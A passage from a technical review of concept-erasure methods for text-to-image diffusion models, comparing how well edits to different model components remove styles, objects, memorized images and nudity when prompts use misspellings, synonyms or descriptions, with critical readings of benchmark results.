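where v* is the anchor's value. The edit replaces everything that came from the overlap with the correct name and leaves the remainder alone. Suppose both vectors have length 1 and a = 0.9. The remainder then has a length of about 0.44, which isn't negligible, but for a typo it presumably reflects the odd spelling more than the painter. Erasure fails if W r is enough to produce the style by itself.

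A cross-attention edit has a partial safeguard against misspellings. The closer a misspelling's vector is to that of the original name, the more likely the unedited model is to draw Van Gogh from it, and the more strongly the edit affects it. A token-embedding edit lacks this safeguard because it acts before the encoder can map the misspelling close to the original name.

### Three edits under one loss

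In 2023, Kumari and colleagues compared their token-embedding, cross-attention and full-denoiser edits directly, using the concept-ablation loss each time.

Four of the targets were particular characters or animals, which the researchers call instances: Grumpy Cat (with the anchor "cat"), Snoopy ("dog"), Nemo ("fish") and R2D2 ("robot"). The other four were the styles of Van Gogh, Claude Monet, Salvador Dalí and Greg Rutkowski, a fantasy illustrator, with generic paintings as the anchor. For each concept, they generated 200 test pictures from ten prompts that weren't among the 200 training prompts, such as "A Nemo in a fishbowl". They also tested related concepts that should survive, such as BB8 and C-3PO after erasing R2D2, and retested each target with its name slightly misspelled.

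When the prompt spelled the name correctly, the token-embedding edit erased instances at least as well as the cross-attention edit. Both took effect early in training. The cross-attention edit did slightly more damage to related concepts. A developer who tested only correct spellings would therefore have had good reason to choose the token-embedding edit.

The spelling test reversed that ranking. "Van Gough" still produced Van Gogh's style and "Nemoo" still produced Nemo after the token-embedding edit, but not after the cross-attention edit. Kumari and colleagues reached the same conclusion for both instances and styles from the misspelled prompts' average scores, which they plot over the course of training.

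An edit could in principle reach misspelled prompts through the start marker, which every prompt shares. Kumari and colleagues' code detaches the marker's vector during training, a step they took from an earlier fine-tuning method. The edit is therefore less likely to have held on "Van Gough" merely because it changed the response to every prompt, which makes the result a little more convincing.

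The paper draws no conclusion about how the full-denoiser edit handles misspellings, and its sample images for the spelling test cover only the other two edits. With correctly spelled names, samples from the full-denoiser edit looked comparable to those from the other two. It probably would not do much worse than the cross-attention edit on "Van Gough", since any change to the denoiser should affect two prompts similarly if their text vectors are nearly the same.

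The finding rests on eight concepts and a few small misspellings. Both illustrated misspellings add a single letter and barely change the pronunciation. "Van Gough" is also a common mistake, so CLIP had probably seen it in captions. A rarer misspelling, such as "Van Gohg", might produce a vector further from that of the correct name, so a cross-attention edit might affect it less. But the unedited model might also fail to draw the style from that misspelling, and only a test that reports how often each model draws the style could separate the two effects. Kumari and colleagues report a standard error below 0.005 for their CLIP scores, but this doesn't measure how much the results would vary with other misspellings.

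The three edits differed in learning rate and batch size as well as location. But given how the token-embedding edit works, its failure is expected almost regardless of training. The cross-attention edit's success depends much more on details such as how strongly the developer trained it and how well the encoder handles typos.

Kumari and colleagues' experiment still seems to be the only direct comparison of these edits on misspelled names, although the paper on DiffQuickFix, which edits the text encoder, includes a few typo examples. More recent benchmarks tend to vary the wording in other ways. For example, the "generality" score in *Erasing More Than Intended?* (2025) covers paraphrased or related concepts.

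### Erasing memorized pictures

In another test by Kumari and colleagues, the full-denoiser edit gave the best results. Image generators sometimes reproduce a training image almost exactly when a user enters its original caption. Kumari and colleagues tested eight known cases, including a poster for the film *Captain Marvel* and a phone case with a picture of a New Orleans house. They counted a generated image as a copy if it scored at least 0.5 for similarity to the original on SSCD, a model that detects copied images.

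On average, the unedited model copied the original in 60.1% of pictures, and the full-denoiser edit reduced this to 0.3%. For a caption about the video game *The Long Dark*, the rate fell from 100% to zero. The highest remaining rate was 1.5%, down from 56.5%, for a picture of Van Gogh's café terrace. One of the eight cases provides little evidence of erasure because the unedited model copied that picture only 4% of the time.

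These figures come from captions that served as target prompts in training, so they provide no evidence about unseen prompts. Unseen prompts would have been a relevant test because the copying didn't depend on the exact caption. When Kumari and colleagues asked ChatGPT for paraphrases to use as anchor prompts, many of the paraphrases also produced the memorized picture. They added the three that did so most often to the target set, which already held the original caption, and kept ten that rarely did as anchors. They could have measured whether the edit covered new wording by holding back some of the paraphrases that triggered copying.

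They don't explain why the full-denoiser edit worked best here. A memorized picture may depend on many layers, including those that process image features, so changing only how the model responds to the text may not be enough. Longer training may also have contributed, since they trained this edit for 800 steps for most of the memorized pictures, compared with 200 for instances and styles.

### A reproduction with indirect prompts

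Garg and Tiwari (2024), in *Unmasking the Veil*, repeated the main concept-ablation experiments on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and found similar trends for Van Gogh and Grumpy Cat. They also tried what they call leakage prompts, which suggest the target without naming it, but they didn't report a misspelling test.

After R2D2 was erased, a prompt for a brave blue-and-white "astromech droid" with two legs and a head like a radar dish didn't produce R2D2. After Van Gogh's style was erased, the prompts "Cafe terrace at night" and "Vase with 15 sunflowers", both close to titles of his paintings, didn't bring it back. The version of the method for memorized pictures did worse. A prompt about volatile cryptocurrency prices still produced the target, "bitcoin".

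These results are weak evidence in both directions. Garg and Tiwari present sample pictures without counting how often each prompt succeeded, and they don't say which weights they retrained for these samples. The sunflower result is also hard to reconcile with the original experiment, in which "starry night painting" still produced Van Gogh's picture after his style was erased. Many people would expect a bitcoin in a picture about cryptocurrency, so it isn't clear that the model should have left it out.

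Their other experiment is more informative about the full-denoiser edit. The instance method had left traces of brand logos on objects, so Garg and Tiwari retrained all the denoiser's weights with settings from the memorized-picture method, using "logo" as the anchor. This removed the Starbucks logo completely in their examples. It also lowered the CLIP score for "logo", and they suspect that the model partly unlearned logos in general. Because they changed several settings at once, the drop can't be attributed to the full-denoiser edit alone.

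*You Can't Have It Both Ways* (Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues, 2026) made a much larger comparison than Garg and Tiwari did and found less encouraging results for indirect prompts. None of the thirteen erasure methods it tested combined strong erasure with good preservation of neighboring concepts. STEREO nearly eliminated leaks from indirect prompts but reduced the generation of neighboring concepts by more than 75%. Sparse methods that act during image generation preserved neighboring concepts but leaked.

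Wang and colleagues attribute this to overlap between concepts inside the model. They prove that the more a target concept overlaps with its neighbors, the more any robust erasure must damage those neighbors. This should be less of a problem for common misspellings than for indirect prompts. If the encoder represents "Van Gough" almost the same way as "Van Gogh", an edit can cover both without affecting Monet.

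## Does erasure extend to synonyms without removing related concepts?

A model that no longer draws a church shouldn't draw one for "minster" either, but it should still draw a monastery. These aims conflict. Minsters and monasteries both look a lot like churches, so CLIP's text encoder probably gives all three words similar vectors. A cross-attention edit that covers "minster" then tends to change "monastery" too. In the earlier worked example, Monet was almost as similar to Van Gogh (0.8) as the synonym was (0.85). A synonym score is therefore hard to interpret without a score for related concepts.

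### The Eiffel Tower test

In 2023, Gandikota and colleagues tested whether ESD-x, their cross-attention edit, depends on exact wording. They erased five phrases for the Eiffel Tower, each from a separate copy of the model: "Parisian Iron Lady", "Famous Tower in Paris", "A famous landmark of Paris", "Paris's Iconic Monument" and "The metallic lacework giant of Paris". They then asked for the tower by name, with prompts such as "People biking towards the Eiffel Tower". The number of pictures showing the tower fell from 79 out of 100 to an average of 38.

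They conclude that ESD responds to the meaning of words and doesn't overfit to specific ones. The result does show that the edit affects more than the words it was trained on. Only one of the five phrases shares a word, "Tower", with the name. If the edit had removed every tower from the images for that phrase and none from the images for the other four, the average would have been 63.

But nearly half of the towers still appeared, so the claim about meaning is too strong. Partial similarity between text vectors would also produce a partial effect. General damage might explain some of the drop too, since ESD-x can change the response to the start marker, which every prompt contains. Pictures of Notre-Dame or the Arc de Triomphe would have helped rule this out, but the experiment tested only one concept and no related ones.

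Gandikota and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, erasing the tower's name and prompting with the paraphrases, which is closer to what a developer needs to know. They report "similar results" without figures. It matters a lot here how often the unedited model draws the tower from these paraphrases, because it might instead draw Notre-Dame for "A famous landmark of Paris" or a woman in armor for "Parisian Iron Lady".

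Tests on artists give some idea of how much ESD-x damages related concepts. Thirteen participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that a picture was by a given artist. Imitations from the unedited model scored 3.21. The score fell to 1.12 after ESD-x erased that artist, but only to 2.92 after it erased a different one. LPIPS, a measure of visual difference, shows more side effects. Erasing Van Gogh changed pictures in his style by 0.35 and pictures in other styles by 0.23.

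### Synonyms for ten kinds of object

In *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025) tested synonyms for the ten object classes that ESD's developers had used. They edited each model to erase five classes at once and keep the other five. The synonyms came from ChatGPT, a thesaurus and image search, and included "trash truck" for "garbage truck" and "petrol pump" for "gas pump". They kept a synonym only if the original class was among the classifier's top five guesses for more than half of the pictures the unedited model generated from that synonym.

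Even with this filter, the classifier's top prediction was correct for 78.0% of the unedited model's pictures prompted with class names, but for only 58.5% of those prompted with synonyms. This study defines the erasure success rate as the share of pictures for which the top prediction is wrong, so the unedited model scores 41.5% on synonyms without any erasure. When the prompt used "cassette deck" as a synonym for "cassette player", the classifier never ranked "cassette player" first, but ranked it in the top five for 95% of pictures.

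The top-five results are easier to interpret because the two baselines are closer together (97.6% and 92.5%). The table shows how often the top five guesses included the class in the prompt. AGE is Bui and colleagues' own method.

| Method | Part edited | Erased classes, by name | Erased classes, by synonym | Kept classes, by name | Kept classes, by synonym |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | None | 97.6% | 92.5% | 97.6% | 92.5% |
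| ESD | Probably all denoiser layers except cross-attention | 11.1% | 18.4% | 56.1% | 62.8% |
| Concept ablation | Probably cross-attention | 3.2% | 32.6% | 66.5% | 80.3% |
| UCE | W_K and W_V | 0.0% | 0.8% | 49.5% | 43.8% |
| MACE | W_K and W_V | 2.4% | 15.3% | 72.8% | 73.3% |
| AGE | Denoiser weights | 4.3% | 37.7% | 95.6% | 90.0% |

Bui and colleagues probably used ESD-u, since they say they follow the original set-ups and ESD's developers used ESD-u for objects. Bui and colleagues also list concept ablation among the methods that modify attention.

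Concept ablation erases a class more reliably than ESD when prompts use the class's name, but less reliably when they use synonyms, where about a third of its pictures still show the erased class. This is consistent with ESD editing the layers that process image features and concept ablation editing the response to words. But the two methods also use different losses, so the location of the edit may not be the reason.

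UCE scored best on synonyms, but it also ruined about half of the pictures of classes it should have kept, including golf balls and parachutes, which look nothing like a church. The damage is so widespread that it's hard to tell how much of UCE's success on synonyms depends on their meaning.

AGE has the opposite profile. It chooses its anchor automatically, by searching for a concept that differs from the target but suffers most from the edit. Its loss is

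‖ e_new(x, target, t) − e(x, anchor, t) ‖² + λ ‖ e_new(x, anchor, t) − e(x, anchor, t) ‖²

The first term makes the model draw the anchor when the prompt names the target, and the second keeps the model's output for the anchor unchanged. Training lowers this loss by changing the model, while the search raises it by changing the anchor. Bui and colleagues found that closely related concepts make the best anchors for preserving other concepts, for example "Clumber spaniel" for "English springer". AGE preserved nearly all the other classes, but more than a third of the pictures generated from synonyms were still recognizable.

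An anchor can also be so close in meaning to the erased concept that it interferes with erasure. When Bui and colleagues searched for anchors in a list of words generated by ChatGPT, the anchors for "church" included "chapel", so the second term penalized any change to chapels. With that list, the classifier still detected the erased classes in 58% of images whose prompts named them, compared with about 7% when the search used ImageNet's class labels.

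Synonyms are hard to separate from related concepts. For example, the synonym list includes "Welsh springer spaniel", a different breed, as a synonym of "English springer", and "paraglider" as a synonym of "parachute".

In a separate experiment, Bui and colleagues measured how erasing a single concept affects others. They used 25 classes in five groups, such as dogs and musical instruments, and an empty prompt as the anchor. Erasing "English springer" made other spaniels much harder to recognize but left most vehicles and instruments alone. Erasing concept A could damage concept B more than the reverse. Two classes that the unedited model already drew badly, "bell cote" and "oboe", got worse whatever was erased. Closely related concepts and weakly learned ones are therefore the ones to check first.

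### The same loss on different layers

Lu and colleagues' test of MACE gives more direct evidence about the effect of where the model is edited, because it includes both ESD-x and ESD-u. They erased each of the ten broad classes in the CIFAR-10 dataset, such as airplane, bird and cat, from a separate copy of Stable Diffusion 1.4. For each model, they generated 200 images from the class name, 200 from each of three synonyms and 200 from each of the nine other class names, then used CLIP to classify the images.

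| Method | Erased class, by name | Erased class, by synonym | Other nine classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 98.6% | 83.6% | 98.6% |
| Concept ablation | 98.3% | 83.4% | 98.6% |
| UCE | 13.5% | 23.2% | 98.5% |
| ESD-x | 26.9% | 31.6% | 97.3% |
| ESD-u | 18.3% | 16.3% | 86.8% |
| MACE | 8.5% | 10.5% | 97.4% |

Relative to the baseline, ESD-x reduced recognizable pictures by 73% when prompts used the name but by only 62% when they used synonyms. ESD-u reduced them by 81% in both cases. The two methods have the same training objective, so the difference supports the idea that cross-attention edits depend more on wording. However, ESD-u damaged the other classes much more.

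ESD-u left fewer recognizable synonym pictures than ESD-x for airplanes, birds, cats and automobiles, with the largest gap for automobiles (32.1% versus 58.8%). Relative to the baseline, however, ESD-u erased birds and automobiles noticeably less well when prompts used synonyms instead of the class names. CIFAR-10 has few closely related classes, apart from pairs like cat and dog, so the last column mostly measures damage to distant concepts.

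Concept ablation erased almost nothing here, even for the class name, so its synonym score provides no evidence about generalization. Bui and colleagues erased most objects with the same method. The difference probably comes from the anchors and other training settings, so you can't tell from a method's name how well a particular version of it erases.

MACE doesn't fit the simple contrast between cross-attention and the other layers. It edits only the cross-attention matrices W_K and W_V, yet it removed 87% of recognizable pictures for synonyms, more than ESD-u, and left the other classes nearly intact. A well-designed cross-attention edit can evidently cover common synonyms.

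### What MACE does about neighboring words

The loss for MACE's first stage, which edits the keys and values of the words around the name, looks like UCE's but uses different vectors:

Σ ‖W e_i − W_old g_i‖² + λ Σ ‖W p_j − W_old p_j‖²

Here e_i is the vector of a neighboring word in a prompt about an airplane, g_i is the vector of the same word after "sky" replaces "airplane", and the p_j come from ordinary captions that the edit should leave alone. Lu and colleagues think information about the target left in neighboring words limits how well other methods generalize. That is plausible for synonyms, because in "an aeroplane over the sea" the vectors for "over" and "sea" contain information about an aircraft, much as they would if the prompt said "airplane", so the same edit should remove some of it.

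The second stage uses eight pictures of the target. A segmentation model marks where the object is, and training reduces

Σ ‖A_i ⊙ M‖²

where A_i is the attention map for one token of the name and M is the marked region. Lu and colleagues concentrate this training on the later denoising steps. In the early steps, a portrait is only a vague outline that could become anyone, so changing the model's predictions there could damage other people's portraits too. In the later steps, the picture already shows a particular person.

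They tested these choices by erasing 100 celebrities and trying to keep 100 others, some of whom shared a first name with an erased celebrity, such as Bill Murray (kept) and Bill Clinton (erased). The unedited model produced recognizable portraits 96.5% of the time for the celebrities to be erased and 93.9% for those to be kept. The rates were 67.8% and 85.1% with the first stage alone, and 4.3% and 84.6% with the full method. When training sampled all denoising steps evenly, they were 18.7% and 61.8%, so focusing on later steps helps considerably in preserving related concepts. None of these tests used synonyms, so they don't show which stage produced the good synonym results.

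Lu and colleagues also trained the second stage on the keys or the values alone. After 50 steps, training only the values left 0.8% of the targets recognizable but preserved 38.7% of the other celebrities. Training only the keys left 12.7% of the targets recognizable and preserved 80.5% of the other celebrities. The gap mostly reflects the strength of the edit, since training the values for only five steps gave almost the same result as training the keys for 50. Training both together did better than training either alone.

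### When the "synonyms" are subtypes

*Erasing More Than Intended?* introduces a benchmark, EraseBench, on which MACE does less well. It tests each erased concept together with three "paraphrases" that should also disappear and several similar concepts that should stay. The researchers used Gemini, Google's language model, to write more than ten prompts per concept, from "A kitten" to elaborate scenes, and generated ten images from each prompt. They then used CLIP to check whether each image showed what its prompt named. The table gives the averages for ten animals.

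| Method | Erased animal, by name | "Paraphrases" | Similar animals to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 86.5% | 90.2% | 85.0% |
| ESD | 24.5% | 50.5% | 65.9% |
| UCE | 41.8% | 68.3% | 82.7% |
| MACE | 15.6% | 37.7% | 66.4% |
| Receler | 8.1% | 20.0% | 65.4% |
| AdvUnlearn | 8.7% | 39.1% | 64.3% |

MACE left 37.7% of the paraphrase pictures recognizable, compared with 10.5% of the synonym pictures in its developers' test. One likely reason is that most of these paraphrases are subtypes. For "cat" they are "kitten", "tabby" and "British shorthair", and for "dog" they include "beagle" and "poodle". A poodle has its own name and typical look, so a model may well have learned it partly independently of "dog". The koala is an exception, since its list contains the true synonym "Phascolarctos cinereus".

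The choice of categories also affects the scores. For "bear", a method is scored on removing polar bears while keeping pandas, even though pandas are bears. A method that erased exactly the concept "bear" would lose points for removing pandas.

Methods that removed more paraphrases did not always damage more similar animals. Relative to the unedited model, ESD, MACE, Receler and AdvUnlearn all lost between 22% and 24% of similar animals, but they reduced paraphrases by amounts ranging from 44% for ESD to 78% for Receler. Receler keeps the original cross-attention layers and adds small "eraser" layers after them.

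The conflict reappears when the concepts to keep are more similar to the erased one. One part of EraseBench erases narrow categories such as "goldfish" and checks similar ones such as "guppy". In that test, Receler reduced recognition of the concepts to keep from 92.1% to 36.7%, while MACE reduced it to 66.9%.

Another part of the benchmark uses pairs such as cup and saucer or sun and moon. Some of its paraphrases are closer to synonyms, such as "mug" for "cup". Here UCE lowered recognition of the paraphrases from 89.8% to 31.4%, but recognition of the partner concepts only from 88.5% to 86.1%. Edits seem to separate concepts that often appear together but look different, like cup and saucer, more easily than concepts that look alike.

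Listing related concepts for protection helps only up to a point. When erasing "cat", adding animals such as the tiger and panther to the list of concepts to preserve improved the images of those animals, but cats began to reappear. Cats came back more as the list of similar animals grew. This is expected of a method that, like UCE, trades off incomplete erasure against damage to related concepts.

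Erasing the main concept together with its paraphrases removed the target more effectively. It also scored higher on an automatic measure of freedom from visual distortions, averaging 78.3% on related prompts, compared with 71.9% for erasing the main concept alone and 71.4% for erasing it with unrelated concepts. A developer who knows the common synonyms may therefore do better to include them in training than to rely on generalization.

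### Can a linear edit spare everything else?

Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Pinpoint Eraser for Text-to-image Diffusion Models via Residual Attention Gate*, argue that cross-attention edits have a more basic limitation. Such an edit changes a key or value by ΔW e, a linear function of the text vector e.

Lee and colleagues prove that the output of a cross-attention layer changes by at most a weighted sum of the sizes of ΔW_K E and ΔW_V E, where E contains all the text vectors in the prompt. Erasing the target concept requires a large change for that concept, while guaranteeing that another concept survives requires a small change for that other concept. They then estimate how small this change can be on average for the many concepts that a developer wants to keep. They model the text vectors of these concepts as clusters, using a mixture of normal distributions.

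For a single cluster with center μ and variance σ² in every direction, the average is easy to calculate:

average of |ΔW e|² = |ΔW μ|² + σ²‖ΔW‖²

where ‖ΔW‖² is the sum of the squared entries of ΔW. The edit can make the first term zero by protecting the center of the cluster. The second term is zero only if there is no edit at all.

The damage may still be small. In the smallest edit from the worked example, the target vector has length 1. Stable Diffusion 1.4's text vectors have 768 entries, so if a typical vector in the cluster is a distance of 1 from the cluster's center, σ² is 1/768. The second term is then a change about 4% as large as the target's, which would probably be hard to see. Holding Monet fixed makes the edit larger and raises the figure to 6%. Erasing 100 concepts with unrelated vectors raises it to 36%.

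By this rough estimate, linearity is a minor problem for one concept and a serious one for a hundred. Real neighbors may be affected more than the estimate suggests, because their vectors point in directions similar to the target's instead of spreading evenly. But the theorem gives only an upper limit on the change in a layer's output, and a high limit doesn't prove that pictures will get worse. MACE's edit to W_K and W_V is linear too, and it preserved most of the 100 celebrities it was meant to keep.

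The Concept Pinpoint Eraser adds a nonlinear component, a residual attention gate, to the cross-attention layers. The gate changes the layers' output for target concepts and suppresses this change for others. An additional loss penalizes any change in the output for concepts that should stay.

A gate could help separate synonyms from related concepts. Suppose it applies the full change to any vector whose similarity to "Van Gogh" is above 0.82 and no change to the rest. The synonym at 0.85 then gets the full change and Monet at 0.8 gets none, whereas the smallest linear edit gives them 85% and 80% of the change. But a description at 0.5 also gets none, so this gate would generalize worse to descriptions than the linear edit does.

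A trained gate also has to learn the boundary between the target and the concepts to keep. If its training examples include "Van Gogh" as the only target and hundreds of other names as concepts to keep, it might well treat "Vincent" as another name to keep. Lee and colleagues report that their method erased celebrities, artistic styles and explicit content while preserving other concepts better than earlier methods did. Lu and colleagues used objects for their synonym test because celebrities and artists have few agreed synonyms. Good results on celebrities and artists are therefore better evidence that the gate preserves related concepts than that it erases the target under other names.

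## Does erasure extend to prompts that describe the concept without naming it?

Descriptions should show whether an edit depends on the prompt's wording or the image's content more clearly than misspellings or synonyms do. "A furry pet that barks and fetches sticks" shares no word with "dog", but Stable Diffusion would likely draw a dog from either prompt. Most of the evidence comes from tests of erasing nudity, since many prompts produce a naked figure without mentioning one.

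### ESD-x and ESD-u on the same prompts

In 2023, Gandikota and colleagues trained ESD-x and ESD-u on the word "nudity" and tested both on the 4,703 Inappropriate Image Prompts (I2P), which they also used to count exposed body parts. The prompts fall into seven categories, and many contain no explicit term. They counted a picture as inappropriate if it was flagged by NudeNet, which detects exposed body parts, or by Q16, which detects many kinds of unsafe content. The table gives the share of inappropriate pictures in each category, with both edits at strength η = 3.

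| Prompt category | Unedited model | ESD-x | ESD-u |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Hate | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Harassment | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Self-harm | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Shocking | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.32 |
| Illegal activity | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| Violence | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.34 |

In the sexual category, ESD-x lowered the share by 34% and ESD-u by 66%. Even at a third of the strength (η = 1), ESD-u had a lower share than ESD-x, at 0.16.

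Gandikota and colleagues attribute the gap to the I2P prompts that don't mention nudity. The result fits that explanation, but they didn't score those prompts separately. ESD-u may simply be the stronger edit, and removing more nudity from every prompt, whether or not the prompt mentions it, would produce the same result. ESD-u trains most of the denoiser, while ESD-x trains only a small part, and η sets the training target but not how closely each edit approaches it. When Lu and colleagues erased objects, ESD-u removed more than ESD-x even from prompts that used the class name.

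Some of ESD-u's lead on sexual prompts could also come from general damage that makes its pictures follow their prompts less closely. Neither model was trained on illegal activity, one of the other six categories, but ESD-u lowered the share of inappropriate pictures there by 44%, compared with 6% for ESD-x. Some of those pictures may have contained nudity, which would explain part of the drop, but general damage could explain another part.

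The results of ESD-u also depend a good deal on which concepts the developer names in training. Gandikota and colleagues trained another ESD-u model on a long list of terms, including "hate" and "weapons". At η = 1, the share for shocking prompts was 0.16 with the list and 0.41 with "nudity" alone. The shares for sexual prompts were nearly the same, at 0.17 and 0.16.

### What the wider effect costs

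ESD-u damages more of what it should keep. In the test on ten object classes, recognition of the classes to keep fell by an average of 15 percentage points, but erasing "French horn" cut it from 75.8% to 49.4%, and erasing "garbage truck" cut it from 77.4% to 51.5%.

Erasing "church" did the least damage but was also the least effective. The classifier still recognized a church in 54.2% of the pictures, down from 73.8%. Judging by sample pictures, ESD-u sometimes removed only the crosses from churches and the ribs from parachutes. An edit that responds to image features can evidently remove only one distinctive detail. A prompt for "a stone building with a steeple where people pray" would presumably still produce a church after such an edit, but without a cross.

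Gandikota and colleagues didn't train ESD-x on these classes, so their figures don't show how much of the damage it would have avoided. ESD-x would probably have avoided most of it, since it hardly affected the classes meant to be kept in the CIFAR-10 test by Lu and colleagues.

Sample pictures are the only evidence that ESD-u affects other painters' styles more than ESD-x does. Gandikota and colleagues measured side effects on styles with LPIPS and human raters, but only for ESD-x.

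The extra damage from choosing ESD-u over ESD-x is also unknown for nudity. At η = 3, ESD-u lowered classification accuracy on ordinary objects by 14%, twice the loss at η = 1, and worsened FID on everyday captions from 14.50 to 17.27, but there are no matching measurements for ESD-x.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Forget-Me-Not*, compared a cross-attention edit with an edit to the whole U-Net. Their method starts from a few pictures of the target and reduces the model's attention to the target's name. The loss is

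Σ ‖A_n‖²

where A_n is the attention map for a token n in the name, and the sum runs over those tokens and the cross-attention layers. Training can take as few as 35 steps, or about 30 seconds.

Both versions forgot the target, but the whole-U-Net version broke the model's ability to generate pictures after fewer training steps. With "broccoli", the model collapsed before it had forgotten the concept. Zhang and colleagues kept the other training settings the same for both versions, so a lower learning rate might have prevented the collapse. They present only sample pictures. The whole-U-Net version also changes cross-attention, so it is a full-denoiser edit, not a counterpart to ESD-u.

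The loss may partly explain the collapse. An attention map depends on both the text and the image features, so when every layer can change, training can lower the loss by distorting the image features until nothing in the picture matches the name. That would damage the picture without teaching the model to avoid broccoli when the prompt asks for "small green trees on a dinner plate". Zhang and colleagues define forgetting as separating a concept's prompts from its visual content. A method can meet that definition even if the model can still draw the concept from any other wording.

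### A repetition in 2024

Bui and colleagues repeated the comparison of ESD-x and ESD-u on I2P in their 2024 paper on adversarial preservation. They ran NudeNet on all 4,703 pictures and counted those in which it found any exposed body part. NudeNet gives each detection a confidence score, so a higher threshold leaves only the clearer cases. The next table combines this comparison with the paper's main results on the same prompts.

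| Method | Part edited | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.7 | Threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | None | 16.69% | 10.91% | 5.46% | 2.02% |
| Concept ablation | Probably cross-attention | 13.84% | 9.27% | 4.74% | 1.68% |
| ESD-x | Cross-attention | 10.25% | 5.83% | 2.17% | 0.68% |
| UCE | W_K and W_V | 6.87% | 3.42% | 0.68% | 0.21% |
| ESD-u | All layers except cross-attention | 5.32% | 2.36% | 0.74% | 0.23% |
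| Adversarial preservation | All layers except cross-attention | 3.64% | 1.70% | 0.40% | 0.06% |

At the lowest confidence threshold, ESD-x removed 39% of the flagged pictures and ESD-u removed 68%, close to the figures from 2023. ESD-x left about twice as many flagged pictures as ESD-u at that threshold and about three times as many at the highest one. The higher thresholds select the pictures with NudeNet's highest confidence scores, which aren't necessarily the most explicit, because the count includes less sensitive body parts such as feet.

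The repetition tests only ESD's loss, which both ESD-x and ESD-u use. Bui and colleagues write that they saw the same pattern with their new method, but they report results only for the version that leaves cross-attention unchanged.

Although UCE edits only W_K and W_V, it removed 59% of the flagged pictures at the lowest threshold and slightly more than ESD-u at the two highest. It also had a better FID than ESD-u on everyday captions (15.98 versus 17.14). In UCE's original paper, however, it did about as well as ESD-x on nudity and clearly worse than ESD-u, perhaps because the two studies gave UCE different terms to erase. The three methods that edit cross-attention removed 17%, 39% and 59% of the flagged pictures at the lowest threshold, a wider spread than the gap between ESD-x and ESD-u.

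Adversarial preservation gave the lowest nudity rates and the best FID of the edited models (15.52), so an edit outside cross-attention can do less damage than ESD-u. At each step, training finds the concept that the erasure is changing most and penalizes changes to it. For nudity, the candidates are the 50 words most similar to the target among 3,000 common English words. They include "body" and "skin", but also "naked" and "sexual", so training can protect a near-synonym of the concept it is supposed to erase. This evidently didn't happen often enough to spoil the result on I2P, although a test on prompts that contain those words would be a better check.

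Bui and colleagues edited components outside cross-attention only to erase nudity. They argue that objects and artistic styles can be described in only a few ways, so editing cross-attention is enough to erase them. That seems doubtful, since almost any object has parts, uses and typical surroundings that a prompt can mention instead of its name. A style can also be described without being named, as in Kumari and colleagues' "starry night painting."

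### A benchmark with 206 concepts

Wei, Nakashima and Garcia (2025), in *EMMA*, a benchmark revised in 2026, tested descriptions on a much larger scale. It covers 79 everyday objects, 50 celebrities, 40 artists' styles, 30 brand logos and seven kinds of unsafe content, which are the I2P categories. For each concept, five types of prompt ask for the target:

| Prompt type | How it refers to the target | Example |
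|---|---|---|
| Name | The usual name | "cat" |
| Prefix | The name fused with another word | "cutecat" |
| Synonym | One of ten synonyms, aliases or nicknames | "kitten" |
| Short description | One of five sentences that avoid the name | "Black canvas high-tops feature the iconic star circle emblem" (Converse) |
| Long description | One of five more detailed versions | A long sentence on Arles, sunflowers and impasto brushwork (Van Gogh) |

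Wei and colleagues used ChatGPT to write the synonyms and descriptions, and human participants checked that the prompts made sense. They generated 30 pictures per prompt and ran a separate classifier for each type of concept. They left out synonyms for celebrities and styles because proper names have few.

None of the five methods in the benchmark edits the text encoder. UCE, MACE and concept ablation edit W_K and W_V. Wei and colleagues describe ESD as a cross-attention method too, but they list both 44 million and 816 million trained weights for it. These are presumably the figures for ESD-x and ESD-u, and they don't make clear which version erased which concepts. They also describe Forget-Me-Not as a cross-attention edit, but list 866 million trained weights for it, far too many for cross-attention alone.

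The published score is the share of pictures in which the classifier does not find the target. It isn't corrected for the baseline rate, although Wei and colleagues also report this score for the unedited models. For celebrities, the unedited model already scores 96.0% on short descriptions, because it almost never draws the right person from a sentence about their career. ESD's score of 99.2% is therefore very weak evidence of erasure, as Wei and colleagues point out for this group.

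The next table inverts the object scores to show the share of pictures in which the classifier still found the target. Forget-Me-Not has its own baseline because Wei and colleagues ran it on Stable Diffusion 2.1.

| Method | Name | Prefix | Synonym | Short description | Long description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited version 1.4 | 94.3% | 76.1% | 59.1% | 70.7% | 76.8% |
| Concept ablation | 83.5% | 73.1% | 59.4% | 74.3% | 78.8% |
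| ESD | 10.3% | 9.0% | 17.9% | 32.4% | 38.3% |
| UCE | 17.4% | 13.2% | 19.9% | 22.0% | 26.2% |
| MACE | 1.4% | 2.2% | 9.5% | 23.6% | 29.5% |
| Unedited version 2.1 | 92.7% | 73.1% | 56.0% | 73.3% | 78.4% |
| Forget-Me-Not | 94.2% | 74.7% | 58.2% | 74.1% | 78.8% |

Concept ablation barely erased objects when the prompt named them, and Forget-Me-Not didn't erase them at all, so their results for descriptions provide no evidence about generalization. The other three methods did erase named objects, but all three erased less when the prompt avoided the name. Erasure weakened most for MACE, which left almost no objects recognizable when the prompt used the name but nearly 30% when it used a long description.

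The prefix prompts were nearly as easy to erase as the plain names. This is a mild test, because "cutecat" still ends in "cat", so the tokenizer may well produce the usual token for "cat". In the table, synonyms look easier to erase than descriptions partly because the unedited model often fails on them, probably because some are obscure, such as a tenth synonym for "toaster".

### Correcting for the baseline

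Dividing each reduction by the unedited model's rate gives a fairer comparison. For long descriptions of objects, ESD reduced the rate from 76.8% to 38.3%, a cut of 50%. The next table gives these cuts for the three methods that clearly erased objects, along with the loss of similar concepts, such as "motorbike" after erasing "bicycle". It omits celebrities because the unedited model rarely drew them from descriptions.

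| Type of concept | Method | Cut, name | Cut, short description | Cut, long description | Loss of similar concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | ESD | 89% | 54% | 50% | 21% |
| Objects | UCE | 82% | 69% | 66% | 9% |
| Objects | MACE | 99% | 67% | 62% | 16% |
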